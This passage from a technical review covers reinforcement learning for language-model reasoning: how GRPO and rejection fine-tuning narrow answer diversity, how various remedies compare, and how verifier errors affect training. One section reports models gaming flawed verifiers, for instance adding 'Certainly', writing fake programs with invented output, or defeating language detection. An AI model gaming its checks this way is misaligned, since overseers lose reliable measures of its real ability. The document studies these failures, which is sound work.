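Two equally common methods don't stay equally common either, because a small sample rarely contains the same number of each. When Lochab and colleagues started their simulation with equal probabilities, GRPO amplified whichever correct output appeared more often, and which one eventually dominated was arbitrary. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population.

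The standard formula for genetic drift gives a rough estimate of how much variety rejection fine-tuning loses. Suppose a loop keeps n right answers to a problem in each round, and the model learns to reproduce them exactly. The chance that two right answers use different methods is then multiplied by 1 − 1/n per round, on average. In the example, this chance would fall from 37.5% to 28% after nine rounds if the loop kept 32 answers per round, and to 3% if it kept four. Methods that work on many problems should survive better, because gains on some problems offset random losses on others.

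A rare method, like a rare right answer, may not appear in the sample. The theory in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) represents this by giving every answer an estimated reward of zero until the model samples it, so an unsampled right answer looks no better than a wrong one.

Keeping only the top-scoring answer can be much worse. Suppose a reward model always scores A slightly higher than B, and the loop draws eight answers and keeps the highest-scoring correct one. It keeps a B answer only if the sample contains no A, so B's share of the training data falls from 25% to 4% in a single round. Choosing a correct answer at random would keep B's expected share at 25%.

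### B-STaR: tracking both limits together

Earlier studies rarely discussed how sample diversity and verifier accuracy change during a self-improvement loop, so Zeng and colleagues tracked both. They first trained Mistral-7B briefly to imitate reference solutions, then ran nine rounds of 500 training steps each on 11,500 competition problems from MATH. In their first experiment, they drew 32 answers per problem at temperature 1. One version of the loop accepted every answer that matched the answer key, and another also used a reward model's score.

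Accuracy rose in both versions, but by less each round. With the answer key alone, the share of distinct equations in right answers fell sharply. Adding the reward model prevented most of this fall, possibly because it favoured sound reasoning over whichever kind of right answer was most common.

The researchers then built B-STaR, which chooses a new temperature and acceptance threshold at the start of every round. To compare settings, they gave each problem a balance score:

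balance score = min(n′/n*, 1) × n′/n,

where n is the number of accepted answers, n′ is the number of distinct right answers among them, and n* is a target. The first factor rewards having enough right answers, and the second penalises wrong ones. The loop trained on 67,500 answers per round to 11,500 problems, which is 5.9 per problem, so the target was 6. If a strict threshold accepts five answers and four are right and distinct, the score is 4/6 × 4/5 = 0.53. A looser threshold that accepts ten, seven of them right and distinct, scores 1 × 7/10 = 0.70.

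Before each round, B-STaR tested a range of temperatures and thresholds on 600 problems and chose the pair with the highest average balance score. The temperature was 0.5 in the first round and 0.8 in the second. It reached 1.1 by the fifth and stayed there except for one round at 0.9. The threshold dropped from 0 to −0.1 after the first round. The average balance score rose from 0.470 to 0.679.

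The table compares results on MATH, where every loop uses 64 answers per problem. "Online" rejection fine-tuning continues training from the previous round's model, as B-STaR does.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | At least four distinct right answers in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the reference solutions | 17.0% | 60.8% | 31.2% |
| Online rejection fine-tuning, answer key only | 23.0% | 57.2% | 38.2% |
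| Online rejection fine-tuning with the reward model | 23.2% | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| B-STaR with the same reward model | 27.8% | 67.2% | 42.2% |

With the answer key alone, pass@32 ended up lower than for the model trained only on reference solutions. B-STaR did better on all three measures and also raised pass@1 on GSM8K from 46.8% to 53.8%.

Changing only the temperature gave 25.0% on MATH, and changing only the threshold gave 24.6%. Using B-STaR's final settings from the first round gave just 18.2%, which is strong evidence that the best settings depend on the stage of training. The scoring rule may explain part of this. Each answer gets a reward-model score between −1 and 1, and right answers get an extra 1. With a threshold of −0.1, every right answer passes, and so does any wrong answer with a reward-model score above −0.1. A weak model sampling at a high temperature writes many wrong answers,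 and some of them will pass.

The 4.6-point gain on MATH is uncertain because the test had only 500 problems. The gain amounts to 23 problems, or about 1.7 standard errors if the two scores were independent. With Llama-3.1-8B, B-STaR scored 29.2%, compared with 27.8% for online rejection fine-tuning and 28.2% for the best alternative. These differences are too small to show which method is better.

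Later work confirms that samples become less varied during training, but it raises doubts about relying on temperature. Token entropy barely changed as the samples from Zou and colleagues' model narrowed, so a loop that adjusted temperature to maintain entropy would have barely changed it. Punjwani and Goldblum, whose method appears below, also use the opposite schedule to B-STaR's, pushing strongly for variety early on and less later. The two schedules may be compatible, since B-STaR's rising temperature partly compensates for the model's growing certainty.

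### Entropy and reward

Token entropy is still the most common warning sign, because a training run can log it without an answer key or labels. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a simple relationship between a model's entropy H and its test score R during training:

R = −a × e^H + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the run. The term e^H is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step. When entropy reaches zero, the model has only one choice and the formula gives a final score of b − a. The constants can therefore predict where a run will level off.

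Cui and colleagues tested eleven models from four families with three reinforcement learning algorithms. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. This is close to the formula's prediction that a run starting with an entropy of 0.4 and losing 73% of it would make 77% of the available gain.

One analysis traces the fall in entropy to the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its score. Entropy falls when a common token leads to a right answer, because training makes that token more common, and rises when a rare token does. Common tokens account for most successes, so entropy nearly always falls overall. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause, and finds that entropy depends on how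 varied the training problems are.

The formula doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain, because a model usually becomes more certain when it moves probability from wrong answers to right ones. It also doesn't show that the predicted ceiling is fixed, since Cui and colleagues' own remedies exceed the ceiling of ordinary GRPO. The more successful remedy, KL-Cov, penalises change on the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the method's page in a training library's documentation, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO once GRPO had levelled off. It raised the average score from 38.6% to 40.6% on a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% on a 32-billion-parameter one.

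Too much entropy can also hurt training. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion", in which a model's choices become so random that noise swamps the training signal. It reports that Clip-Higher, a part of DAPO, prevented entropy from collapsing but didn't stop performance from stalling later. Clip-Higher raises the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability, which helps rare tokens most because the limit is proportional to a token's current probability. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) instead adjusts the limit during training. Halfway through a run, its models had about the same pass@1 as the alternatives but a higher pass@32.

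It is hard to name one entropy level that is safe for every model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring, but the answers from Zou and colleagues' model became less varied with entropy near 2. Tracking entropy within one run is more informative than comparing it between models.

### Higher accuracy with less variety

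Before B-STaR, *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) documented the loss of variety in loops with an answer key. It tested rejection fine-tuning and training on pairs of right and wrong answers, both separately and in alternation. Pass@1 usually improved for four or five rounds and then levelled off or fell slightly. On GSM8K, the best version raised Mistral-7B's score from 61.8% to 72.8%.

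Over the same rounds, Mistral-7B's answers became less varied in wording, embedding distance and equations. Part of the drop in equation variety, measured as the share of distinct equations across 50 answers per problem, may come from the model becoming more accurate. Right answers repeat more equations than wrong ones, so the share can fall even if the model uses the same methods in the same proportions. The average embedding distance between answers doesn't have this problem, and it fell too, so the loss of variety was probably real but smaller than the equation counts suggest.

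Wu and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K and tested them on algebra problems from MATH. Rejection fine-tuning made the models worse at the algebra problems. Training on pairs improved the overall score but widened the gap between easy and hard problems. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a milder case in programming, where quadrupling the number of samples per accepted answer raised pass@1 by 6% but lowered diversity by 4% and accuracy on hard cases by 1%.

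### Temperature and entropy bonuses

Variety helps later rounds when it produces correct answers to unsolved problems or keeps a second correct method available. Extra wrong answers are much less useful. GRPO needs a few for comparison, but any more use up samples and give the verifier more chances to accept a mistake.

Raising the temperature adds both kinds of variety. The earlier model with 90% accuracy uses A 80% of the time, B 10% and the wrong answer 10%. Sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1.5 would change these to 67%, 17% and 17%. The chance that a group of eight contains B would rise from 57% to 77%, but the error rate would also rise from 10% to 17%. Temperature is easy to change, but raising it increases a rare right method and an equally rare mistake by the same amount.

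An entropy bonus has the same weakness, since it rewards uncertainty about the next token whether or not the answer is right. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), GRPO with an entropy bonus had almost the same pass@k as plain GRPO from k = 1 to 256, and was slightly worse at small k. A bonus for variety between whole answers helped a little more, mainly at large k. In small runs on olympiad problems, *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) found that an entropy bonus and a novelty bonus both reached a pass@32 of 28.0%. The run with the entropy bonus peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the run with the novelty bonus stayed stable through step 20.

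Adding the entropy term to each token's advantage gives less consistent results. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) introduced this method and reports that it improves reasoning, but in the olympiad experiment the method did worse than the baseline, with a pass@32 of 17.0%.

### Rewarding unusual right answers

A bonus for novelty can apply only to correct answers, so that new kinds of mistakes aren't rewarded. Jiang and colleagues multiply each answer's advantage by that answer's distance from the centre of the group, which strengthens training towards unusual good answers and away from unusual bad ones. They also sometimes ask the model to improve on an earlier solution using a very different approach.

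Lochab and colleagues' method, UCPO, leaves the total push on right answers unchanged but gives more of it to the less likely ones. In the GRPO group with three A answers and one B answer, GRPO gives A 75% of the total push. If the model is three times as likely to write each A answer as the B answer, UCPO at full strength gives A and B 50% each. UCPO adds negligible computation. However, it uses the probability of the whole text, so an unusual wording of method A also counts as rare.

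Zou and colleagues use a language model to label each proposal's method family. The loop then lowers the rewards of families that usually score well, but the best proposal from each family in the group keeps its full reward. This protects variety of method better than a measure of wording can, but it requires reliable labels.

### Rewards based on pass@k

Another approach is to train for pass@k instead of pass@1. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for one such method, PKPO. In a group of n answers, a right answer gets a reward of k/n. A wrong answer gets k/n times the chance that k − 1 of the other answers, chosen at random, include a right one. When that chance is high, a wrong answer gets almost the same reward as a right one.

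With eight answers and k = 4, the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers is 0.29 if one answer is right, 0.14 if two are, 0.01 if four are, and zero if five or more are. The method therefore concentrates training on hard problems and stops training on a problem once the model solves it often enough. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would cancel most of this effect, because it rescales any two reward values to the same pair of advantages.

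The reward is the same for every correct method, so the more common method is still reinforced more. A pass@k reward mainly protects coverage of hard problems. It can also slow gains in pass@1 because it gives less reward for making a fairly reliable answer more reliable.

### Filtering by difficulty and staying near the starting model

Difficulty filtering stops training on problems the model nearly always solves. In the three-option example, dropping the problem at 90% accuracy would leave the ratio of A to B at 8:1 instead of letting it reach 74:1. Little is lost, because in Rad and colleagues' equations a model at 90% accuracy improves about a fifth as fast as it does at 50%, where progress is fastest. The success rates can be calculated from the groups of answers that GRPO already samples. The developer should occasionally retest the dropped problems, because training on other problems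 could make the model worse at them.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model can preserve the ratio directly. In the ideal result described earlier, the probability of every right answer is multiplied by the same factor, so A and B stay at 3:1. Accuracy in the example would stop at 64% with a penalty strength of 1 and reach 99% with a strength of 0.2. In theory, then, a weak penalty keeps the methods in proportion with almost no loss of accuracy. In practice, the model learns only from the answers it samples, and the penalty requires keeping a second copy of the model. Neither Lochab and colleagues nor Punjwani and Goldblum use it.

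### Comparing the remedies

Lochab and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO and six alternatives, then tested them on five sets of math problems. The table gives the average change from GRPO across the three models. The last column shows what share of the equations in correct answers are distinct.

| Method | What it favours | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Distinct equations |
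|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Right answers equally | 41.1% | 74.3% | 0.182 |
| Entropy bonus | Uncertainty about any token | −0.7 | +1.0 | 0.154 |
| Entropy term in the advantage | Uncertain tokens | −1.5 | +2.7 | 0.181 |
| KL-Cov | Less change on high-covariance tokens | −0.6 | +1.0 | 0.174 |
| Pass@k reward | Hard problems | −5.6 | +2.0 | 0.187 |
| Smaller updates on easy problems | Hard problems | −1.9 | +2.4 | 0.184 |
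| UCPO | Less likely right answers | −0.6 | +4.0 | 0.215 |

Every alternative raised pass@64 and lowered pass@1 on average. The entropy bonus reduced the variety of equations in correct answers, which suggests that much of the extra uncertainty was in wording or mistakes. The pass@k reward lowered accuracy the most. KL-Cov's earlier accuracy gain on Qwen2.5-7B did not reappear. Its pass@1 on that model was 2.4 points below GRPO's, though it beat GRPO on another 7-billion-parameter model.

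UCPO had the best balance, but the comparison comes from its own developers. Its largest gain over GRPO was 13 points, on one of the two AIME papers among the five tests. Each paper has only 30 problems, so that gain amounts to four problems. On the stronger 7-billion-parameter model, UCPO beat the entropy term by only 0.2 points in pass@64. Favouring unlikely right answers looks promising, but it needs a larger independent test.

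### Exploring with a separate model

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, argue that novelty bonuses cause trouble because the model that explores is also the one that developers want to use. A reward for mathematics can't detect damage to the model's other abilities. When they added a novelty bonus to DAPO, its scores on tests of general ability fell below those of the starting model. In their alternative, ExpDis, one or more explorer models get the bonus, and a separate student learns only from their filtered answers:

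1. They trained the explorers with a bonus for right answers that looked unfamiliar. A small network learned to predict features of the explorers' answers, and its prediction error measured unfamiliarity. Giving the bonus to wrong answers as well had encouraged novel nonsense.
2. They kept right answers that finished within the length limit and didn't repeat themselves, then chose the shortest for each problem, up to 500 per round.
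3. The student imitated these answers and then trained with DAPO and no bonus.
4. The improved student became the starting point for the next round's explorers and student.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over five mathematics tests. The full version used four rounds.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| DAPO with a novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
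| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| ExpDis, full version | 51.8% | 83.0% |

ExpDis improved both accuracy and coverage, unlike most methods in the previous comparison. It used the same number of reinforcement learning updates as the shorter DAPO run, plus an imitation stage. The student's learning rate was a fifth of DAPO's, so smaller updates could explain some of the difference. Filtering and the student's reinforcement learning both mattered, since leaving out either one gave slightly lower scores than DAPO on the 2024 AIME.

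The student's reasoning strategies became more varied over the four rounds, approaching the variety of the explorers' strategies. Its wording became less varied while its accuracy improved, and Punjwani and Goldblum conclude that varied wording isn't a useful target for exploration. The novelty bonus also made the explorers' reasoning less likely to support their final answers, so anyone using this method should check the reasoning before training the student on it.

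## What verifier errors do to training

A verifier's errors can slow a self-improvement loop, stop it early, or make the model worse than it was before training. The outcome depends on both the kind and number of errors. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. The chance of a systematic error also depends on some other feature of the answer, such as its format, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid the error.

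### Why J sets the direction

Rad and colleagues work out the effect of random errors in their simplified model of GRPO. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the argument runs as follows:

1. A right answer gets an average mark of TPR and a wrong one gets an average mark of FPR. The difference is J.
2. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every mark, which leaves this difference unchanged. It then divides by the standard deviation of the marks, √(A(1 − A)), where A is the share of answers the verifier accepts.
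3. A training step raises the model's score for answering correctly by an amount proportional to p(1 − p) times the result, because it has to compare right answers with wrong ones.
4. Each unit of that score raises accuracy by p(1 − p).

Putting these together gives

speed of improvement = η × [p(1 − p)]² × J / √(A(1 − A)),

where η is the step size. Every factor except J is positive, so accuracy rises if J is positive, falls if J is negative, and stays the same on average if J is zero. In this model, any positive J eventually leads to perfect accuracy, and a smaller J just makes the journey longer. With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

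Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changing some of the unit tests' verdicts. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 steps per run and eight answers per problem. The last column of the table applies the formula, adjusted for groups of eight, to a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, its average accuracy before training.

| J | FPR | Share of right answers rejected | Pass@1 after training | Change in points | Starting speed, relative to a correct verifier |
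|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 | −8% |

When J was positive, the gains roughly matched the formula. When J was slightly negative, the formula implied a slow decline, but the model lost almost all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and marked wrong, lowering J further. The runs were too short to show whether a verifier with a J of 0.3 would eventually produce the same accuracy as a correct one.

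At a J of 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives. The model was still getting most answers wrong, which explains this better than Rad and colleagues' account does. When wrong answers are common, a verifier that accepts 70% of them produces much more varied marks than one that rejects 70% of the right answers, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the useful signal more. In the formula, the two verifiers train the model equally fast when its accuracy is 50%, and above that the one with false negatives is slower. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to how fast the last few errors disappear late in training, but their own equations predict that false positives do less harm at that stage.

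Random verifier errors slow training. If training also penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, they lower its final accuracy too, as El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. With a penalty strength of 1, their equation predicts that a model that starts at 25% accuracy will level off at 81% if the verifier is always correct, but at 48% if it gets a quarter of its marks wrong. With a penalty strength of 0.2, the two figures are almost 100% and 99%.

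### How many random errors a loop can tolerate

Some experiments found that loops tolerate many random errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025) inverted the marks on 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the marks were correct. Yue and colleagues measured the same base model at 34.5%, so much of the rise probably came from learning the answer format.

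Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on the MBPP programming problems and inverted every mark in a randomly chosen share of the groups. Compared with the error-free run, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point when they inverted up to 20% of groups, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The test had only 90 problems, and the plausible effect of inverting 20% of groups ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

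Inverting every mark in a group is a fairly mild error because it exactly reverses the group's advantages. If this happens to one group in five, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its normal size. Plesner and colleagues found that inverting individual marks did more harm. Inverting 10% of the groups lowered the best score from 90.0% to 89.1%, while inverting the marks of 10% of individual answers lowered it to 86.4%.

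One likely reason is that only changes to individual marks affect the advantages in groups where every answer is right. Inverting every mark in such a group leaves the marks identical, so GRPO still gives each answer an advantage of zero. Changing 10% of individual marks puts at least one false rejection in 57% of such groups of eight. If a group has exactly one, the rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65.

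Other models failed at much lower error rates than J predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of marks were inverted, although J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues trained several models on MATH with an FPR of 30% and a false negative rate of 40%, for a J of 0.3. Compared with error-free training, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points, while Qwen3-4B lost 27.

Gupta and Joshi point out that this experiment used a drift penalty, a fixed amount of training and no limit on the size of individual updates. Restoring the limit raised accuracy by about 6 points in a short test. Small batches may also matter, because lowering J shrinks the useful part of an update but not its randomness. Halving J therefore requires averaging over about four times as many answers to get an equally reliable direction. The formula leaves this out because it describes only the average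 update.

### Can random marks teach anything?

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), as Gupta and Joshi describe it, found that random marks raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct marks. Random marks have a J of zero, so training on them should not have improved the model. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

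Memorised test problems may explain part of this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly led to collapse. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) also found that random rewards were no better than no training. Its own judge-based reward beat random rewards by 4.0 points and did as well as rewards from an answer key.

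Researchers still disagree about why random marks sometimes help. One rival explanation is that GRPO's limit on update size reinforces habits the model already has. Under either explanation, a developer who sees accuracy rise can't assume that the verifier caused it. The random-choice control described earlier can help check this, with random marks in place of randomly chosen answers.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

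Random errors are convenient to study because their rates stay the same whatever the model does. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied systematic errors by adding them to a verifier that was otherwise always right. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training lasted 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four answers per problem. The two main models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when the verifier made no errors.

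| Verifier | Pass@1, Qwen3-1.7B | Pass@1, OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 85.6% | 93.5% | normal training |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
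| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

The systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them, even when the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repeated words that made the language detection software misidentify the language. But a model can't avoid false negatives this way if the verifier rejects every answer to a whole category of problems, because the model then gets no useful signal from that category.

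Systematic false positives were much worse. With the verifier that accepted approximate answers, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then passed, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from and improvement stopped. The model plateaued well below what it could have reached, but it kept its ability to solve the problems.

The two trigger words led to different outcomes because the models associated them with different ways of answering. To use "Certainly", they added it to the start of a mostly sound solution. To use "python", they wrote what looked like a program and then made up its output. Qwen's pass@16 was 90.0% after training with "Certainly", almost the same as with the correct verifier, but 4.0% after training with "python". A better verifier could therefore still find right answers among the samples after the plateau, but rarely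 after the collapse.

### Why a low error rate can still lead to collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain these differences with two measurements of the starting model: how often the trigger appears, and the trigger's conditional advantage. The conditional advantage is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a correct verifier. In the earlier group of eight answers to 17 × 24, right answers had an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If a trigger appeared in one right and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage would be +0.58. A positive value means answers with the trigger are right more often than average.

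They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. The table shows four of them.

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, because they spread along with the correct reasoning. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage either disappeared or took over, depending on how common they were at the start. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of solving the problem.

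At the start of training, an answer with the trigger always passes, while an ordinary answer passes only about 20% of the time. This advantage shrinks as the model gets better at arithmetic. A rare trigger appears in few groups, so the model may learn the arithmetic before the trigger spreads. A common trigger can spread first, and once every answer contains it, correct answers earn no more reward than wrong ones.

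With the trigger "reason step by", the verifier had an initial FPR of roughly 14%, for a J of about 0.86, but training against it destroyed the model. Random false positives with a J of 0.5 lowered the same model's score by only 6 points. A developer who chose between these verifiers by initial J would therefore pick the more harmful one.

Another experiment shows the same effect without trigger words. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted approximate answers so that the wrong answers it accepted were either all overestimates or all underestimates. This reduced the initial FPR, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. A one-sided verifier may teach the model to guess too high or too low, whereas a verifier that accepts errors in both directions gives it no reason to favour either.

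The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit it, and training was nearly normal. This fits the idea of a race, since correct arithmetic soon passed more often than the trigger did.

The same verifier flaw can also harm one model but not another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw involving that word had no effect. But a verifier that accepted approximate answers made this model collapse at most of the tolerances tested, while the two main models only plateaued. The Qwen model could already get close to the right answer, so this verifier did little to reward exactness.

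These experiments used simple artificial errors, and real verifiers may have several flaws that interact. Plesner and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced unit tests with language model judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-8B peaked at 87.1%, close to the 90.0% it reached with unit tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then got worse while the judge's marks kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct answers, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each result comes from a single run.

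Real false positives don't always lead to this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Gupta and Joshi trained a model against MBPP's incomplete unit tests. The errors inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. The flaws probably differed from problem to problem, so the model had no single trick to learn.

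### Wrong answers in the answer key

A perfect checking program still gives wrong marks if the answer key is wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this with a set of mathematics problems whose answer key consisted of supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Earlier research had found that the model learned surprisingly well from this set. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

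They removed these and retrained the model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 10.0 points lower on the AIME than after training with a correct key. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. The retrained model's pass@k for k above 1 was up to 6.1 points below the base model's, so training had also reduced coverage.

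The average loss across five tests grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong to 9.8 points when all of it was. The model may have memorised parts of the tests that predate it, but the loss also appeared on newer ones.

Zhu and Kang found a similar effect with naturally occurring mistakes. They checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions that a model must turn into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7–12.1% lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

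This is compatible with the studies in which models tolerated random errors, because the errors are different. If the answer key lists 308 as the answer to 17 × 24, J is negative every time that problem appears, as it was for the earlier verifier that accepted the most common answer. If the verifier instead makes new random errors on 20% of its marks, J is 0.6 on every problem, and the mistakes average out. A key with some wrong answers can still have a positive J when all the problems are pooled, just as pooling can hide a verifier's failure to rank answers to the same question.

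The wrong answers were also mistakes the model already tended to make, so it could easily match the wrong key. As a result, its rewards during training were on average 149% higher than with the correct key. A developer watching only the reward would have thought the run was going very well.

The papers' numerical results disagree less than their titles suggest. Inverting 40% of the marks lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 3.8 points, and making half of the answer key wrong lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by a little over 3. Both models still learned a lot, but noticeably less than they could have. Whether that counts as "good enough" depends on what it would cost to correct the key.

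### When the error rates change during training

Developers usually measure a verifier's error rates before training, on answers from the starting model. Training changes the model's answers, so the error rates can also change even if the verifier stays the same, which is called drift.

An earlier example showed that a loop stops improving once the model writes only answers that the verifier accepts. This can happen even if the verifier looked almost perfect before training. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and the verifier's only mistake is to accept one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 1.6% of all answers. The verifier's FPR starts at 2% and its J at 0.98, but once the model reproduces only the accepted answers, the FPR is 100% and accuracy stops at 93%.

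Drift does more damage on hard problems. If the model starts at 1% accuracy and the FPR is again 2%, accuracy stops at 34%. The result could be worse with GRPO, because it gives more weight to the most common accepted answers, which here are wrong.

A test set from before training would still show an FPR of 2%, because it contains mostly mistakes that the model no longer makes. New answers may also contain mistakes that the old ones didn't. For example, a stronger model can make errors that are harder for a judge to spot.

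Direct evidence of drift is limited. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that a fixed reward model for reasoning steps became less accurate as reinforcement learning continued. For verifiers that compare answers with a key, they call drift a hypothesis, because most of the evidence comes from comparing different models rather than following one through training. Egashira and colleagues clearly show drift in their experiments, but they designed the errors to be easy to exploit.

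### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the verifier's error rates, a simple formula removes their average effect:

corrected mark = (mark − FPR) / J.

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with an error-free verifier. GRPO would cancel this correction when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so El Mansouri and colleagues also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without verifier errors. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the formula works there unchanged.

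The error rates of two reward models were estimated on a labelled fifth of the GSM8K training problems. Correcting for these errors in Dr. GRPO training raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2% with one reward model and from 64.0% to 68.5% with the other. Qwen3-0.6B gained about 2 points with each. On programming problems, with a much less accurate reward model, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

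Removing errors may not have caused these gains. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the FPR has no effect because the method already subtracts the mean, so the correction only divides every advantage by J. This is equivalent to taking larger steps, or to weakening the drift penalty relative to the reward. In one test with artificial errors, the corrected model scored 71.0%, while a model trained without errors scored 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but a poorly chosen step size or penalty in the error-free run could also explain the gap. A fair comparison would tune both settings for the uncorrected model.

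Dividing by J also doesn't identify which answers the verifier marked wrongly. Zhu and Kang tried a related correction on their faulty answer keys, using the true error rates. It did no better than ordinary GRPO, and sometimes did worse on the database questions, but correcting the key itself worked. An average error rate is little help when the verifier is right on some problems and misleading on others.

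### Repairing the verifier

Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers (false negatives), and a second verifier can catch some of these errors by rechecking rejected answers. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to do this. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised final accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false negatives only delayed training, but a delay still lowers accuracy if the developer stops at a fixed number of steps.

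The second verifier has to be strict, because it can add false positives but never remove any. Suppose an answer checker has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of zero, and its rejected answers go to a judge with a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 34%. If their errors are independent, the combined TPR rises to 98%, but the FPR rises to 34%, so J falls from 0.90 to 0.64. The judge also gives the model new flaws to exploit. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues didn't report TinyV's own FPR.

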